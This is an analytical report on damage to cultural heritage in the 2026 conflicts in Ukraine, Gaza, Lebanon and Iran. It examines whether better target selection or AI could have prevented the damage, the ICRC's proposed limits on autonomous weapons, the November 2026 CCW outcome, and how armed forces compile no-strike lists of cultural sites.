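Accusations of deliberate destruction are common. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Strikes Damage St. Volodymyr’s Cathedral, Kyiv WWII Museum* quotes Ukraine's culture minister, Tetiana Berezhna, calling every case of damage "an attempt to destroy our historical memory". The NAD brief attributes the losses in Gaza to "deliberate airstrikes and ground operations". Finestre sull'Arte reports that the Commission of Inquiry alleged war crimes related to the systematic destruction of cultural property. Israel says it considers the sensitivity of such sites and adheres to international law.

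Proving that an attack on a particular site was deliberate takes evidence of what the attacker knew and intended. On 15 June 2026 a Russian missile struck the Kyiv Pechersk Lavra, a monastery more than a thousand years old, and set it on fire, according to *Ukraine*, published by Norad, Norway's development agency. Russian planners almost certainly knew about the monastery. But the missile may have missed another target, or an interceptor may have knocked it off course, and the damage alone does not rule out either.

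The Second World War museum in Kyiv has been damaged three times since 2022, and h.ua reports that in October Russian forces again hit already damaged sites in Kyiv and in the Donetsk and Kherson regions. These repeated hits could result from a campaign against heritage or from years of bombarding the same cities.

Better target selection would not have prevented a deliberate attack. A commander who wants to destroy a monastery has not misidentified it, and more accurate software would only make it easier to hit. Preventing such an attack depends on someone in the chain of command refusing the order, or on the commander fearing punishment.

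### Sites that the attacker said were in military use

Israel's military said it struck a Hamas "terror tunnel" at the Great Omari Mosque in Gaza City. Daily Sabah reported that the military provided no public evidence and that Gaza's endowments ministry denied the allegation. The UN commission was not aware of any evidence of a tunnel shaft there, and said that even a legitimate military target at the mosque would not have justified damage on that scale.

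How better target selection could have helped depends on who is right about the tunnel. If there was no tunnel, Israel's intelligence was wrong, and a stricter check before the strike might have saved the building. If there was one, Israel might still have been able to seal the shaft or use a smaller weapon. Software that works from overhead images would do little to settle the question, because a mosque's roof looks the same with or without a tunnel under it.

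The dispute over Beaufort Castle in Lebanon is similar but concerns a larger area. By 9 June 2026, nine days after the castle's capture, UNESCO had confirmed damage to it. *International organisations and Lebanese culture ministry issue warnings* (Ditmars, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. An Israeli military spokesman called the area a "strategic geographic asset" from which Hezbollah had launched about 400 missiles at northern Israel, and said troops were dismantling a major underground site in the rock. Lebanon's Directorate General of Antiquities replied that the Hezbollah infrastructure in the published maps and videos was far from the castle and unrelated to it. It also warned that such claims could be used to justify attacks on the castle.

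Both accounts could be true, because the Israeli account is about the ridge and the Lebanese account is about the castle. A target file that marked each launch site and tunnel entrance could have kept the castle out of the attack, but a file on "the Beaufort area" could not. More precise files would have mattered less if the aim was to take the hilltop. The castle's position has military value, and Israel used it as a base from 1982 to 2000.

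In July 2026 an Iranian deputy heritage minister said that the ministry owned only 38 of the 149 damaged monuments and that other bodies, including the armed forces, held the remaining 111, according to Radio Farda's Persian-language report *میراث فرهنگی از نامه به خامنه‌ای برای انتقال برخی تأسیسات*. The remark raises the possibility of military use at many more sites. The report's headline also mentions a letter to Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, about moving some facilities away from the protected surroundings of historic monuments, where heritage officials evidently thought they did not belong.

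The figure of 111 shows that the heritage ministry did not hold most of the damaged monuments. It does not show how many the armed forces held, because the deputy minister grouped all the other bodies together. It also does not show how the buildings were used or whether any of them was the target of a strike. An army can own a historic house and use it as a museum or leave it empty, and a strike on an office block can damage a neighbouring monument whoever owns it. So the remark does not mean that the 111 monuments were lawful targets, or that the 38 held by the ministry were free of soldiers. A decision-support system would be wrong to treat military ownership as proof of military use.

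### Blast and debris from strikes nearby

On the second day of the war in Iran, a strike near Arg Square in central Tehran damaged Golestan Palace and parts of the neighbouring Grand Bazaar. The palace, Tehran's only World Heritage site, is a complex of eight main buildings begun under the Safavid dynasty and expanded under the Qajars in the nineteenth century. Photographs in The National (2026) show splintered woodwork, piles of broken glass and damage to the palace's Hall of Mirrors. Iran's heritage ministry blames the American and Israeli attacks. Neither the United States nor Israel appears to have explained publicly what the target was or whether its planners expected damage to the palace.

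The Irish Times (2026) reports that a strike in Isfahan left Chehel Sotoun with shattered windows and mirror-work and cracked walls. According to Michigan Public, UNESCO attributed the damage to shock waves, and the same strike damaged the Ali Qapu Palace and the Abbasi Jame mosque on Naqsh-e Jahan Square. Hiru News reports that Iranian media identified the building hit as the provincial governorate. Israel said it was attacking facilities of the Revolutionary Guard Corps, but that statement does not establish whether the governorate was one of them or why it counted as a military objective.

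The governorate stands in the seventeenth-century Dawlatkhaneh complex in the historic centre, so the target may itself have been cultural property or part of a protected group of buildings. If so, the attackers had to consider cultural importance both in applying the rules on attacking cultural property to the governorate and in estimating the damage to the nearby Chehel Sotoun pavilion. A check that only compared the aim point with the pavilion's coordinates would have missed the governorate's own possible protection.

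Planners probably had the palaces' coordinates. UNESCO says it gave them to the combatants before the war began, according to The Irish Times. If the data reached the people who planned the strikes, better information about where the palaces stood would have changed little.

Whether different target selection would have helped depends on what else the attacker could have done. If the governorate was not a military objective, a correct assessment would have ruled out the strike and saved the mirror-work at Chehel Sotoun. If it was, planners could still have looked for a target elsewhere with a similar advantage, or used a smaller weapon. Any such analysis of the strike near Arg Square is speculative because the target is not public.

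Some evidence suggests that the United States avoided such damage in earlier wars. A Reuters investigation in June 2026, which Geranpayeh cites, found no examples of damage to UNESCO-listed sites in two decades of American and allied campaigns in Iraq, Syria, Libya and Afghanistan. The comparison covers only listed sites, and the war in Iran included strikes on government districts in the middle of historic cities, so planners had not necessarily become less careful. But the finding weakens the argument that damage to World Heritage sites is an unavoidable result of a large air campaign.

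### Demolition and ground operations

Shortly after midnight on 30 July 2026, Israeli forces set off 700 tonnes of explosives near Beaufort Castle, five days after the castle joined the World Heritage List. Lebanon's National Centre for Geophysics recorded seismic waves equivalent to a magnitude 3.8 earthquake. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Defence Minister Israel Katz said the explosion had destroyed "terror tunnels in the Beaufort area" that Hezbollah had built as part of a plan to invade communities in Galilee.

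Lebanon's culture ministry denied rumours that the castle was gone. It said the explosion could have caused damage, but nobody could assess the site while Israel occupied it. Geranpayeh (2026), in *Unesco urged to investigate after Israeli forces trigger explosions*, quotes an unnamed Lebanese official who put the blast about 800 metres away and thought damage "highly likely", because much smaller explosions had caused damage in other areas. UNESCO had confirmed other damage in June, but the damage from this explosion remains unconfirmed.

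In Gaza, ground operations account for an unknown share of the losses. The EAMENA survey found that extensive damage continued after early October 2025, around the time of the ceasefire. Demolition, earth-moving or further strikes could explain some of this. The Commission of Inquiry documented credible allegations of looting at several sites, including the Qasr al-Basha palace and a French archaeological school's warehouse. According to the NAD brief, the suspects were members of the Israeli forces or other actors.

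Target selection has little to do with damage of this kind. The troops who laid the charges near Beaufort controlled the ground, and Israel had known the castle for decades. The troops could choose how much explosive to use at once and whether to collapse the tunnels in sections, perhaps after surveying the castle. A commander has far more time for these engineering decisions than for deciding whether to strike a launcher that may drive away. Looting involves no targeting, and only discipline and guards can prevent it.

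### Strikes with no known target

In early June 2026 a strike hit the entrance to the ancient city of Tyre in southern Lebanon, which had already been damaged in the first three weeks of the war. ICOMOS reported direct damage to the entrance precinct, administrative buildings and archaeological warehouses, but could not assess the full extent because of the fighting. Tyre was under enhanced protection by then, and ICOMOS condemned the strike as an attack on a World Heritage property. It is unclear whether Israel was aiming at the site, at people or equipment at its gate, or at something across the road.

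Each possibility would call for a different remedy. If Israel was aiming at something beside the site, a map of the site's full extent might have helped. Warehouses and offices at the edge are easy to leave out when a database records an ancient city as a single point at its center. If Israel was aiming at a vehicle at the gate, waiting for it to drive off might have been enough.

The strikes on Odesa and Kyiv between 18 and 20 November 2026 are also hard to classify, although Ukraine's culture ministry documented the damage in detail. The strikes damaged about 20 heritage sites, according to The Village Україна's *Російський обстріл пошкодив 20 об'єктів культурної спадщини в Одесі та Києві* (2026). Twelve were in the historic centre of Odesa, a World Heritage site. They included the Kalio Palace, a monument of national importance, and the Roman Catholic cathedral, but most were less prominent: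 apartment houses from around 1900, two shops, and a technical college built in 1953. The attack on Odesa killed at least four people. UNESCO condemned it, according to the Museums Association's *Cultural heritage bodies condemn Russian air strikes on Odesa and Kyiv* (2026).

In Kyiv, drones damaged St Volodymyr's Cathedral, though its murals survived. A blast wave damaged the Hall of Glory and the entrance of the Second World War museum. The ministry's list also includes St Michael's Golden-Domed Cathedral, a university building, the Dutch embassy building and the Paton Bridge.

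Ukraine regards the strikes as part of a campaign against its culture. The Village Україна gives no Russian account of what they were aimed at. The attack that damaged the Paton Bridge also damaged three other bridges in Kyiv, so the river crossings may have been among the targets. The Paton Bridge is a protected structure, but an army might want to cut it simply because it carries traffic across the Dnipro. That would not explain the damage to buildings in the centre of Odesa. Without the aim points, nobody outside the Russian forces can tell whether the planners chose the wrong targets or the drones missed.

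One attack in Odesa damaged twelve heritage sites. The historic centre is so dense that almost any target there has protected buildings around it, so even a careful planner could have done little to avoid damaging them. Choosing another building on the same street would not have helped. Only a target outside the centre or a much smaller explosion would have substantially reduced the damage.

### Whether AI proposed any of the targets

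No published inquiry appears to have linked damage at a cultural site to a target proposed by AI. The account of AI-assisted targeting at Minab concerns a school. The UN commission's reported findings on the Omari Mosque concern the evidence for a tunnel and the scale of the destruction, and would apply equally to a target that an analyst had found without AI.

The lack of a finding that AI was involved is weak evidence that it was not. Armed forces rarely publish how they chose a building as a target, and UNESCO's counts record which sites were damaged but not who or what picked the aim point. A building's remains do not show this either, because a bomb does the same damage whether an officer or a program proposed the target. Only the attacker's own records could show whether AI was involved in Isfahan or Odesa.

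## Deciding which targeting decisions a machine may make

Armed forces can use software at any stage of targeting, but the law does not allow them to leave every decision to it. For the citadel with enemy observers in its tower, the legal test depends on where the citadel is, how important it is, whether the enemy is using it for military action at that moment, whether the attacker has a feasible alternative and has given a warning, and who makes the decision. A force can settle some of these questions weeks ahead and store the answers as data, but the answers to others may change while a weapon is in the air.

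### What a force can settle in advance

Location is the easiest thing for a machine to check. A citadel doesn't move, so a program can compare an aim point with the citadel's outline in a database in a fraction of a second. Collections are harder because they move. If the citadel's museum sends its manuscripts to a warehouse in the next town, planners who rely on the old database entry will have the wrong location, and the warehouse may look like any other.

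Cultural importance is a matter of judgement, but a person can make that judgement long before an attack because a monument's place in a people's heritage rarely changes quickly. Once an expert has listed a monument as cultural property, software can apply that decision as often as needed. Unlisted buildings are harder to handle because an expert may have assessed them and found them ordinary, or nobody may have assessed them. Software that treats every unlisted building as ordinary will be wrong about any important building the list omits.

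Information about present military use goes out of date fastest. Sensors can pick up signs of such use, such as radio traffic from the tower or vehicles in the courtyard, and software may notice them sooner than an analyst would. But these signs do not establish that the tower is a military objective. The radio may belong to the museum's guards, and even if it belongs to the observers, the signal does not show what military advantage destroying the tower would bring.

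Judging whether a feasible alternative exists requires knowing what the rest of the force could do. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that autonomous weapons have far less processing capacity than a headquarters, and expects them to perform only a few tasks late in the targeting process, such as matching an object against a target profile. A loitering munition above the valley has no data on the infantry company that could reach the enemy guns within the hour. Software at headquarters might have that data and could list the options with estimated times and losses. Somebody would still have to decide how much extra risk to the attacker's own soldiers an alternative may involve before it stops being feasible, and there is no agreed scale for deciding this.

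A machine can transmit a warning, but a person has to judge whether circumstances permit one and how long to wait for the observers to leave. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which building it will strike, and so cannot warn the people inside. The ICRC argues that if an autonomous weapon would make an effective warning impossible, the rules on precautions may require the attacker to use another feasible weapon that would allow one.

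The rank requirement seems the simplest to automate, because a program can block an attack on a listed site until a battalion commander has logged in. But a senior officer is involved in order to consider alternatives, and the login proves only who approved the attack, not whether that officer considered any.

Stored data are much better grounds for stopping an attack than for approving one. If an aim point falls inside the citadel's outline, software can halt the attack and pass it to an officer without judging anything else. If the aim point falls outside every outline on the list, most of the legal test still has to be applied. A force could therefore let software block attacks on cultural sites without letting it authorise any. Soldiers under fire may then have to wait for a review, and an enemy who learns of the practice may park launchers under old walls. But a mistaken block, unlike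 a mistaken strike on a medieval tower, can be reversed, and an officer can do so within minutes.

### The ICRC's argument for a limit on targets

The ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its position paper on these weapons reaches that limit in five steps:

1. People must determine whether an attack is lawful. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but those who plan, decide on or execute the attack cannot hand over the legal determination.
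2. With an autonomous weapon, they must make it by the time they switch the weapon on, because no human intervenes after that. The ICRC therefore treats every strike as an attack that begins at activation. It compares this with the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.
3. The user does not know which object will trigger a strike, or when and where. So the user must be satisfied at activation that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes.
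4. Nobody can do this unless the number of possible outcomes is small and the legal status of the possible targets is likely to stay the same until the strike.
5. Objects that are military only by location, purpose or use can lose that status quickly. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried troops for a time and then went back to civilian use. A tank or a military radar keeps its status, and sensors can more easily tell it from a civilian object.

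The ICRC proposes the limit as a new treaty rule to add to existing law, and says it matches what most forces already do.

Sari disputes the second step. He reads Article 57 of Additional Protocol I as requiring verification of the actual object that the weapon is about to strike, so the duty continues until a person or machine has identified that object. A user who sends a weapon to search the valley for rocket launchers can establish beforehand that launchers are military objectives, but not that the particular object the weapon selects will be a launcher rather than a lorry. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law and picking out the individual target, and he distributes these tasks between the operator and the machine. Because an attacker can weigh incidental damage only after verifying the target, his analysis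 also implies that this weighing is incomplete at activation whenever verification is incomplete.

Sari's reading has a practical advantage for cultural property. If the Second Protocol's duty to verify that a target is not protected cultural property continues after launch, a weapon that can check the citadel's outline just before striking should do so, and an operator with a working link should keep watching. The ICRC would presumably welcome both measures, but it holds that technical features alone do not satisfy the duty to take precautions.

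The last two steps are also slightly too strong. Whether a target's status stays the same depends on how long the weapon is active as well as on the kind of object. If a soldier can see observers in a tower and activates a weapon for thirty seconds, the observers are unlikely to stop using the tower in that time, but they could stop during a six-hour search. The argument therefore supports short activation periods at least as strongly as a limit on types of target, and the ICRC asks for both.

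A target's stable military nature does not guarantee that a strike on it is lawful. Coalition commanders chose not to attack Iraqi fighter aircraft beside the ziggurat at Ur. The aircraft were military by nature, and an autonomous weapon programmed to target fighter aircraft would have struck them. The ICRC soundly claims only that the risk of hitting a civilian object is lower with targets of this kind.

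### What the limit would mean for cultural property

The ICRC's position paper does not discuss cultural property, but its proposed limit would apply to it. A monument, museum or archive almost never becomes a military objective unless the enemy uses it. Under the limit, nobody could set an autonomous weapon to attack such a building, whatever the enemy was doing inside. These weapons could not attack the citadel's tower even while the observers were directing fire from it. The attacker could still strike the tower with another weapon if a person had applied the whole legal test.

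The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Without this rule, a force could program a weapon to look for soldiers with radios, send it to the citadel, and describe the damage to the tower as incidental. Under both rules, only equipment could trigger a strike.

But armed forces often park equipment beside monuments. A rocket launcher at the foot of the citadel's wall and a tank in its courtyard are both military by nature. The limit allows an autonomous weapon to strike either, and the strike may bring down the wall. Another item on the ICRC's list would confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A citadel that nobody is using for military purposes is a civilian object, so this rule would keep the weapons away from it and out of almost every historic town. States that accepted only the limit on types of target would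 prevent deliberate autonomous attacks on monuments, but not the more common harm of damage from strikes on military equipment nearby.

A historic fortress that is still a barracks could be considered military by nature or only by use. O'Keefe and colleagues would say that it contributes to military action through its use, so autonomous weapons should not target it. An attacker could answer that a fortress the army never gave up is military by nature, because it was built for war and soldiers still live in it. The ICRC's examples do not settle the question, because they are all weapons, vehicles, ships, aircraft or radars.

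If the attacker is right, the ICRC's limit permits the strike. The limit's rationale also applies, because a building that has housed troops for two hundred years is unlikely to become civilian during a drone's flight. But the fortress is also cultural property, so attacking it also requires imperative military necessity, which can disappear within minutes. The limit does not include this second condition, because it does not apply to most targets. States could close the gap by excluding all cultural property from target profiles, whatever has made it a military objective.

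Armed forces would lose little from this. Autonomous weapons are useful against things that move, hide or appear without notice. Because a fortress does none of these, a planner who wants to attack one has time to look up its coordinates and ask a lawyer whether the attack would be lawful.

The limit does not apply to decision-support systems, so software could still propose the barracks or the tower as a target for an officer to approve.

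### Whether the Second Protocol already requires a person to decide

For cultural property under general protection, the Second Protocol allows only an officer to invoke military necessity, normally one who commands at least a battalion. In urgent cases the officer may command a smaller force, but an officer must still make the decision. Letting a weapon make it autonomously would breach this rule, however little time there was.

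A battalion commander might try to satisfy the rule in advance by declaring that necessity justifies striking any historic building in a valley if someone inside it directs artillery by radio during the next six hours. The commander might then launch an autonomous weapon to find such buildings. Article 6 does not expressly forbid such a general decision, but it allows the waiver only for as long as the property has been made into a military objective, and only if no feasible alternative exists. The commander cannot judge either condition for a building that nobody has identified yet.

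A decision about one known tower is easier to defend. The commander could consider the alternatives, warn the enemy, and then send a loitering munition to strike the tower if it detects a transmission from there within the next ten minutes. A person has then chosen the target and judged that the strike is necessary, and the weapon determines only when to strike. If the observers heed the warning and leave, the transmissions stop and the munition does not strike. The commander would still need to be able to recall the munition in case another unit captured the enemy guns first.

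Under general protection, the duty to warn applies only when circumstances permit. In an emergency it may not apply at all, so it does not exclude machines from targeting decisions in the same way.

The rules on rank and warning are stricter for sites under enhanced protection, but the exception to them is wider. Under Article 13, these rules do not apply if immediate self-defence does not permit compliance, and no lower-ranking officer is named to decide instead. If a system automatically returns fire at the source of incoming shells, and the shells come from a listed castle, the rules on rank and warning would not stop it. Its users would still have to meet the remaining conditions, which are that the attack is the only feasible way to end the enemy's use of the castle and that they have taken all feasible precautions. They could hardly have established either before the first shell landed.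 One could argue that the officer required under general protection must still decide, but Article 13 does not say so. A force that wants to be safe should therefore program such systems not to return fire at listed sites without a person's approval.

None of this binds the United States, Israel or Russia, which have not joined the Protocol. The 1954 Convention does, but it specifies a rank only for the few sites under special protection, where an officer commanding at least a division must establish the necessity. When these states attack any other cultural property, the requirement that a person decide rests on the more general principle in the ICRC's first step.

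### The case against new limits

Russia opposes additional rules for weapons that use AI. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions. The delegate also said that the weapons have humanitarian advantages and that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

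The argument that existing law is enough is stronger for cultural property than for most civilian objects, because the treaties protecting it are already detailed. Even without new rules, a commander who worked through the whole legal test for every possible strike would rarely be able to use an autonomous weapon near a monument. But specialists disagree about what the test requires, which weakens the argument. The ICRC and Sari read the same article of Additional Protocol I and differ on whether the duty to verify a target can end when the weapon is activated. Two armies could disagree in the same way while both believed they were obeying the law.

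Supporters of military AI also expect it to make attacks more accurate and reduce human error. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) accepts that this would be reasonable if armed forces built and used the systems with sound engineering practice, but concludes that they have not. It cites reports from Gaza that software designed to generate large numbers of targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm. Those reports concern decision-support systems and harm to people, so they are indirect evidence about autonomous weapons and damage to monuments. But they show that software that could in principle make attacks more accurate can still lead to more destruction if a force uses it to attack more targets faster.

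Precision can spare a building, and the benefit comes from a small explosion and time in the air. An autonomous loitering munition with a small warhead could wait until the launcher drove away from the citadel's wall, and so could a remotely piloted drone with the same warhead. A crew with only a large bomb and one pass over the target would not have that option. Removing the human operator adds to the benefit only where the operator cannot do the job, for instance because the enemy is jamming the link, and then nobody can call the weapon back.

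The United States relies on policy as well as law. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (version of 25 January 2023, cited in Sari 2026) requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This would probably include the munition waiting for a transmission from the tower.

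A commander could read "appropriate" as requiring a personal decision on every strike near a monument, or only a careful choice of search area that morning. The requirement to allow human judgement does not by itself limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. Because the directive is the department's own policy, the department can rewrite it without any other country's consent.

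### What states decided in November 2026

States have discussed these limits for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements for a possible agreement, and adopted its report in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed.

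The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a measure under which states should restrict the weapons to "military objects". The ICRC regards this as a version of its limit, although "military objects" is looser than "military objectives by nature". The measure was no longer in the draft by July 2026, and in August the ICRC proposed a single clause to restore it. Austria's delegate said after the September session that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

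The treaty's Seventh Review Conference then had to decide whether to start negotiating a binding treaty, and it ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to do so. The legal news service JURIST attributed this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

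Instead, the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at around two in the morning on the last night, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

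The December 2025 draft does not mention cultural property or any other specially protected objects, such as hospitals, but some of its general provisions would still help. Under it, states should limit the area, duration, types of target and number of strikes, and ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, so a munition could not extend its search into the old town by itself. The draft also prohibits using these weapons to attack civilian objects, which covers the citadel as long as nobody uses it for military purposes.

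Once the observers climb the tower, that prohibition no longer covers it. Its protection then depends on rules about military necessity, the search for alternatives and, for some states, the rank of the commander who decides and advance warning of the attack. The draft includes these rules only through its general requirement to comply with humanitarian law. The expert group changed the text repeatedly between December and September, so the final wording may differ. States could add a sentence on cultural property during the next two years of drafting, but either Russia or the United States can block it.

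## Compiling a no-strike list of cultural sites

Software can block a strike on a citadel only if somebody has put the citadel into its data. Armed forces keep such data in a no-strike list. The most detailed public rules for these lists are in the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015).

### No-strike lists and restricted target lists

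Hospitals, schools, embassies, museums and mosques belong on the American no-strike list because their function is civilian. Commanders list such places to avoid breaking international law or harming relations with allies and local people. They can therefore list a shrine that has no special legal protection but matters greatly to people who live nearby.

A restricted target list contains valid military targets on which a commander has placed limits. For example, it might include a radar station beside a museum, with a note that only a small bomb is allowed and that a named headquarters must approve the strike. A commander may set limits because of collateral damage, for political or environmental reasons, or because the target is more useful as a source of intelligence. The United States requires its commands to keep this list separate from the no-strike list. If a planner put the museum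 itself on the restricted list, anyone who relied on that list would take it for a military target that could be struck with the right weapon and approval.

A cultural site can stand inside a military objective. If a historic chapel stands inside a barracks, for example, the barracks goes on the target list and the chapel goes on the no-strike list with its own outline. Analysts must assume that the chapel still has its protected function unless someone confirms otherwise. Listing the chapel does not rule out an attack on the barracks.

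NATO also uses both lists. In its targeting doctrine, NATO (2016) called for particular care with targets near listed objects. The United States declined to accept the paragraph containing this guidance as worded, because it holds that the duty to reduce collateral damage comes from the principle of proportionality, not from the duty to distinguish military from civilian objects, as the paragraph stated.

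In 2017 NATO's two strategic commands issued Directive 086-005 on cultural property. According to CHAC (2023), a Nordic research centre on heritage and armed conflict, the directive goes beyond the law of war to cover strategic and tactical concerns. According to *Targeting with Due Regard to Cultural Property* (Jux and Parker, 2023), NATO's definition of cultural property includes cultural objects and all places of worship, so a village church that falls outside the 1954 definition still counts.

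### Choosing the sources and the sites

Compiling lists of cultural sites is technically the job of the states that have joined the 1954 Convention (Stone 2022, in *Protecting Cultural Property in Armed Conflict*). The obvious source is the culture ministry of the country where the fighting will take place, but few ministries send their registers to a likely enemy, so armed forces have relied on other sources.

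UNESCO can provide the locations of sites that states have registered or nominated under its treaties. The Blue Shield, a non-governmental organisation founded in 1996 by international bodies for archives, museums, monuments and libraries, has compiled lists for Libya, Mali, Syria, Iraq and Yemen. Its American committee led most of this work, and experts from the country concerned checked the lists where possible. The Blue Shield's international secretariat had only one full-time and one part-time employee in 2022. Museums and universities supply much of the underlying knowledge, especially about excavations.

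Some forces have their own specialists. Britain set up a Cultural Property Protection Unit in 2018, staffed by reservists who work in fields such as archaeology, conservation and building surveying. It supports targeting and operational planning, and coordinates with civilian heritage authorities. In the United States, a division of the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a database of cultural, religious and other protected places. The database listed more than 100,000 places worldwide by 2017, according to *NATO and Cultural Property* (Rosén, 2017), the report of a NATO-funded research project.

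*Preservation of Cultural Heritage in Conflict Zones*, a critique of American practice, points out that no formal process exists for deciding which cultural property merits protection. The Joint Chiefs do set an order of work. Analysts start around existing targets or designated search areas. If there are none, they take national capitals first, then regional capitals, then cities in order of population, and then everything else. This order suits hospitals and schools, but it can leave an uninhabited ruined city in the desert until last, and fighting may reach the site before analysts list it.

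### Recording outlines and assigning categories

American analysts must locate a protected site as accurately as they would a target. They record its centre and corner points, and the Joint Chiefs encourage suppliers to send a full outline. Positions taken from satellite images with a resolution of five or ten metres are not reliable enough for automated damage estimates.

The DIA then checks for typical database errors, such as inaccurate city-centre coordinates, mismatched names and numbers, and duplicate records for the same place. A mosque whose name has two common spellings can end up with two records. If an analyst later corrects the outline in one, the mistake remains in the other.

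Each facility also gets a category. Category I, the more sensitive, includes religious, cultural and historical institutions as well as hospitals, embassies, refugee camps and dams. Within it, museums, archives, libraries and monuments have separate numerical codes, while ruins, archaeological sites, citadels and castles share one. Category II includes private housing, theatres, parks and shops.

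These codes describe function, so they are a poor guide to heritage value or legal status. A village mosque and the Masjed-e Jame in Isfahan have the same code. The apartment houses from around 1900 that Russian strikes damaged in Odesa would count as residences unless an analyst had recognised them as heritage. American commands can generate a basic no-strike list from a core set of codes that excludes residences, so such a list would include every recorded church in Odesa but omit the protected houses.

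### Sharing the list and removing sites from it

The American commander for a region approves the list and distributes it through a classified intelligence database. Allies without access receive it by other means, such as e-mail. Outside experts who know about the sites cannot enter data themselves. The existing rules allow a museum curator, for example, to contact a command by phone, fax or e-mail, but staff must then copy the details into the database, which takes time and introduces errors. *Preservation of Cultural Heritage in Conflict Zones* calls for an unclassified way to send in data.

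If the enemy uses a listed site for military purposes, the regional commander, or someone the commander has designated, can move it from the no-strike list to a target list. This must happen before a strike, and the command must record when and why. Forces may attack without this step only if intelligence confirms the military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are under fire from the site. Either exception could apply to the observers in the citadel's tower.

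Removal from the list depends only on military use, so a legal adviser must not treat removal as permission to strike. A strike must still meet the test of imperative military necessity.

Another rule suits schools better than monuments. If a site shows no sign of returning to its civilian function after twelve months, the Joint Chiefs recommend deleting its protected record and keeping only the military one, although analysts should continue to review the deleted site. A school that has been an arms depot for a year may never reopen as a school, but a medieval citadel remains cultural property throughout an occupation. It would be safer to keep the citadel's heritage record permanently and mark the military use as temporary.

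A site's legal status can also change quickly. When more Lebanese sites gained provisional enhanced protection on 1 April 2026, any no-strike list from March that recorded their legal status became out of date.

### The lists for Iraq in 2003

Thirteen heritage organisations told the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, that British heritage experts had written to the government before the invasion and mostly received no useful answer, because no ministry had taken responsibility for the subject. On 2 February 2003, less than seven weeks before the invasion, a Royal Navy officer informally approached the archaeologist Peter Stone. Stone, Roger Matthews of the British School of Archaeology in Iraq, and Neil Brodie, a specialist in the antiquities trade, listed the country's most important historic sites. The Iraq Inquiry's *Military planning for the invasion, January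 to March 2003* reports that these sites were then added to British military maps.

American scholars drew up a separate list for the Department of Defense. Stone has since called the British and American efforts uncoordinated and far too late. Britain's culture ministry learned of Stone's work only afterwards. The ministry's September 2003 review, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes, found that coalition forces had "by and large" followed instructions not to target historic sites.

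The worst losses came from looting. The American office for reconstruction and humanitarian aid had listed places for troops to secure, but Brodie recounts that nobody had to act on the list. In April looters ransacked institutions including the National Museum and the National Library and Archives in Baghdad. Rosén adds that most of the damage to Iraqi heritage came over the following nine years, as forces built and expanded bases and left sites unguarded.

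A no-strike list could have prevented very little of this. The same coordinates could have helped engineers choose ground for a base and commanders decide where to post guards, but someone had to order them to use the information.

### The list for Libya in 2011

For the air campaign in Libya, the DIA passed NATO heritage data from academics and the American committee of the Blue Shield, and UNESCO sent a dataset directly to NATO's secretary general. NATO's intelligence centre "checked and trimmed" the data, in the words of a 2012 NATO review that Rosén cites, and entered the result in the targeting system as a no-strike list.

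The review credited NATO's success in sparing Libyan heritage largely to these outside suppliers. It warned that NATO had no process for obtaining such a list and so could not count on receiving one in time for another war. The 2017 directive was a partial response.

Supporters of such lists often cite Ras Almargeb, the Roman fort near Leptis Magna that survived the coalition strike on a radar there. The fort was on the list that experts had submitted. Stone can only assume that it was then added to the no-strike list, and Rosén found no record of how planners used that list or whether it changed their choice of weapons. Planners might also have recognised the fort in aerial images. The Libyan case shows that outsiders can get a list into a targeting system during a war, but it is weaker evidence that the list saved particular buildings.

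### UNESCO's coordinates in the 2026 Iran war

In 2026 UNESCO sent site coordinates to the governments of Iran, the United States and Israel. Global Times' *UNESCO confirms with GT* (2026) reports that the coordinates covered the World Heritage List, the tentative list of possible nominations and the list of property under enhanced protection. UNESCO's own statement, reproduced in ArtDependence's *UNESCO expresses Concern over the Protection of Cultural Heritage Sites* (2026), refers to World Heritage sites and "those of national significance". If the Global Times description is complete, the coordinates left out most of the monuments on Iran's national list.

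By 11 March UNESCO had counted damage at four of Iran's 29 World Heritage sites, according to Arab News' *UNESCO fears for fate of historical sites during Iran war* (2026). It is not publicly known whether American or Israeli staff added UNESCO's data to their no-strike lists, or whether the lists already included the sites. The Serbian weekly Vreme reported that the Pentagon had not commented on the damage and that Israel's military said it was "not aware" of claims that UNESCO sites had been damaged.

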